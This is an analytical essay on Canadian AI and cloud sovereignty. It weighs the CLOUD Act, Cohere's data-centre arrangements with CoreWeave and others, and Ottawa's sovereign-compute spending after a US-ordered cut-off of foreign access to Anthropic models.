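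Cohere used the shutdown to argue against relying on foreign AI providers. Its co-founder Nick Frosst said that a single country which sometimes shuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on", and the company reported a "huge number" of inquiries, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*. While the models were still off, its chief executive called renting AI from foreign providers a national security risk, according to Nolan's (2026) *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*. Cohere sells the alternative, so its warnings are weak evidence of the risk, but the inquiries suggest that some customers had reached the same conclusion.

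### Three data centres

*Digital sovereignty* is a country's ability to make its own decisions about the data, software and infrastructure it relies on. A country can lose some of it when a foreign government can read its data or stop a service it uses. A measure that reduces one of these risks may not reduce the other.

If a provincial health ministry keeps patient records in an Ontario data centre owned by an American company, Canadian law covers the building, its workers and its power supply. But *Canada's AI Moat Is a Mirage* explains that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American law enforcement compel US-based companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A contributor to an AI Now Institute discussion describes such local clouds as a way of selling "sovereignty as a service" to governments that cannot afford their own.

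The Washington think tank ITIF agrees that a server's location does little to settle the question of sovereignty, but its conclusion is friendlier to American companies. Its report, *From Sovereignty to Control* (Zhang 2026), argues that control matters more than ownership, and that the important questions are who can get into a system and under what conditions and constraints. If the ministry encrypts its records and keeps the only key, the company can hand over only scrambled text. This works well for an archive but less well for AI, because a model ordinarily has to work on readable text. Encryption also does nothing to keep the service running if Washington orders the company to stop.

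If the ministry moves the records to a Canadian company that also operates in the United States, that company may well fall under American jurisdiction, whoever its shareholders are. ThinkOn, for example, stores data for the federal government and owns eleven data centres in Canada and another eighteen in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to Unpublished's *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* (2025). The law professor Michael Geist (2025) argues that Canada's larger telecom companies carry much the same legal risk as the American giants. He quotes the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, as admitting that a Canadian supplier "does not guarantee data will be outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts".

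Geist also points out that most smaller providers lack the money and expertise to handle the security risks. A ministry that chose a supplier only because it does no business in the United States could therefore protect the records from a US court but make them easier for criminals to steal.

Canadian ownership offers more protection against a shutdown than against a demand for data. The CLOUD Act covers handing over data and does not let anyone turn off a Canadian hospital's servers. A company with its headquarters and main customers in Canada could give up its American business and keep operating at home, though that would be costly. An American company that defied its own government would have no comparable fallback. Geist's objection is therefore very strong on privacy, but it does not show that ownership is irrelevant.

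Cohere's data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, combines most of these problems. Cohere received $240 million in federal support for the $725 million project in 2024, according to an opinion piece in the Western Standard. But CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company, built and runs the centre. The arrangement is confusing enough that the Canadaland podcast episode *#1210 Evan Almighty* (2025) needed a clarification that the data centre was American-owned and Cohere was not.

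Cohere had a practical reason to choose CoreWeave, which had Nvidia's sought-after chips through a partnership, while ThinkOn and Cerio, another Canadian alternative, used different technology. Cohere appears to have preferred quick results to a slower investment in Canadian suppliers. As a result, a Canadian model runs on American chips in an American company's building in Canada, and Canadian taxpayers cover part of the cost. An order under the CLOUD Act could require CoreWeave to hand over any data it controls there. If the US government told CoreWeave to stop serving Cohere, Cohere would still own its models and could run them elsewhere, though perhaps not quickly.

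Cohere has since found computing capacity elsewhere. Hemmadi (2026) reported in June 2026, in *Cohere turns to Bell's AI alliance for more Canadian compute capacity*, that Cohere would use an expanded data centre in Merritt, British Columbia, operated by Buzz HPC with hardware from the Canadian company Hypertec. Cohere's chief executive has also said that the United States provided about 80 percent of its revenue in 2025 and less than half by early 2026, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. Both changes make the company harder for Washington to pressure, although neither puts it beyond the reach of American courts.

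### What Ottawa did

The real government accepted part of the imaginary minister's diagnosis but adopted little of the proposed cure. It plans to spend $2 billion over five years on "sovereign" computing capacity, according to Policy Options. In September 2025 Carney said that his new Major Projects Office would support a "Canadian sovereign cloud", but Osborne (2025), in *What Does a 'Sovereign Cloud' Really Mean?*, noted that he offered few specifics. BetaKit reported in *Canada hopes to build a sovereign cloud to counter US dominance* that American cloud companies were soon among those offering to provide "sovereign" services. This was to be expected, since the government had announced the funding without defining "sovereign".

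A national strategy, *AI for All*, followed in June 2026. In *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues*, Lowey (2026) put its cost at $2.3 billion. That figure may overlap with the $2 billion, since strategies often count money that a government has already promised. On BNN Bloomberg (2026), an interviewer asked Cohere's Joelle Pineau whether the new compute would help Cohere or the hyperscalers. She said more capacity would help her company "right now", but did not say who else would gain.

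Hirsh's minister wanted public ownership, with citizens in charge, but Ottawa has mostly backed companies. Solomon helped bring about a deal between Cohere and the telecom company Bell, and told The Logic that Canada should be "unapologetic about championing our champions". Ottawa also created a Crown corporation, the Canada Strong Fund, but it invests alongside private capital and does not run AI services for towns and First Nations. A Canadian champion may protect the country from Washington, but it does little about Hirsh's other complaint, that AI serves shareholders. A successful one could concentrate power in Toronto instead of California.

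The obvious objection to doing more is the cost. At the price of the Cambridge project, $2 billion would pay for fewer than three data centres. Experts at a webinar that Lowey covered thought even $2.3 billion was too little to make much difference to the infrastructure Canada builds, owns and operates. They saw no need for Canada to own everything, because France and Germany use American clouds and models under local rules. ITIF's own Canadian centre hosted the webinar, so their views are not independent support for Zhang's report. But a separate article in Policy Options takes a similar position, recommending "trusted hybrid sovereignty", in which Canada uses allied hyperscalers where they offer scale but keeps legal control and the right to audit them.

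The June cut-off is the best reply to this argument. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and could not, and a right to audit the company would not have restored the service. Rules like France's and Germany's can govern a supplier's behaviour, but they cannot cancel an order from the supplier's own government. The power to switch a system off is surely a form of control, so Zhang's test of control, applied strictly, favours some Canadian ownership.

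Supporters of public infrastructure also make an economic argument. *Policy Options* warns that if public money goes to data centres that foreign companies largely control, Canada risks paying for its own dependence. In BetaKit's *What is the economic promise of a Canadian sovereign cloud?*, an executive at Hypertec said Canadians should be "homeowners" instead of "paying rent", with government as an early and reliable customer. Hypertec sells the hardware, and the comparison makes buying it look better than it is, because a house can last a century while AI chips fall behind within a few years and a government would have to keep replacing them. But rent also rises, and a public owner can reserve computing time for people who would never be a cloud company's best customers, such as a band council building a dictionary of its language.

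Hirsh's minister promises to outbuild the private sector, which Canada almost certainly cannot afford. A smaller public system looks much more feasible. It could run an open-weight model, which no foreign company could withdraw, on machines owned by a Canadian public body. The model would often be worse than Fable 5, but it could still answer questions about building permits during an 18-day cut-off, and the town could keep using a better American model for the rest of the year.
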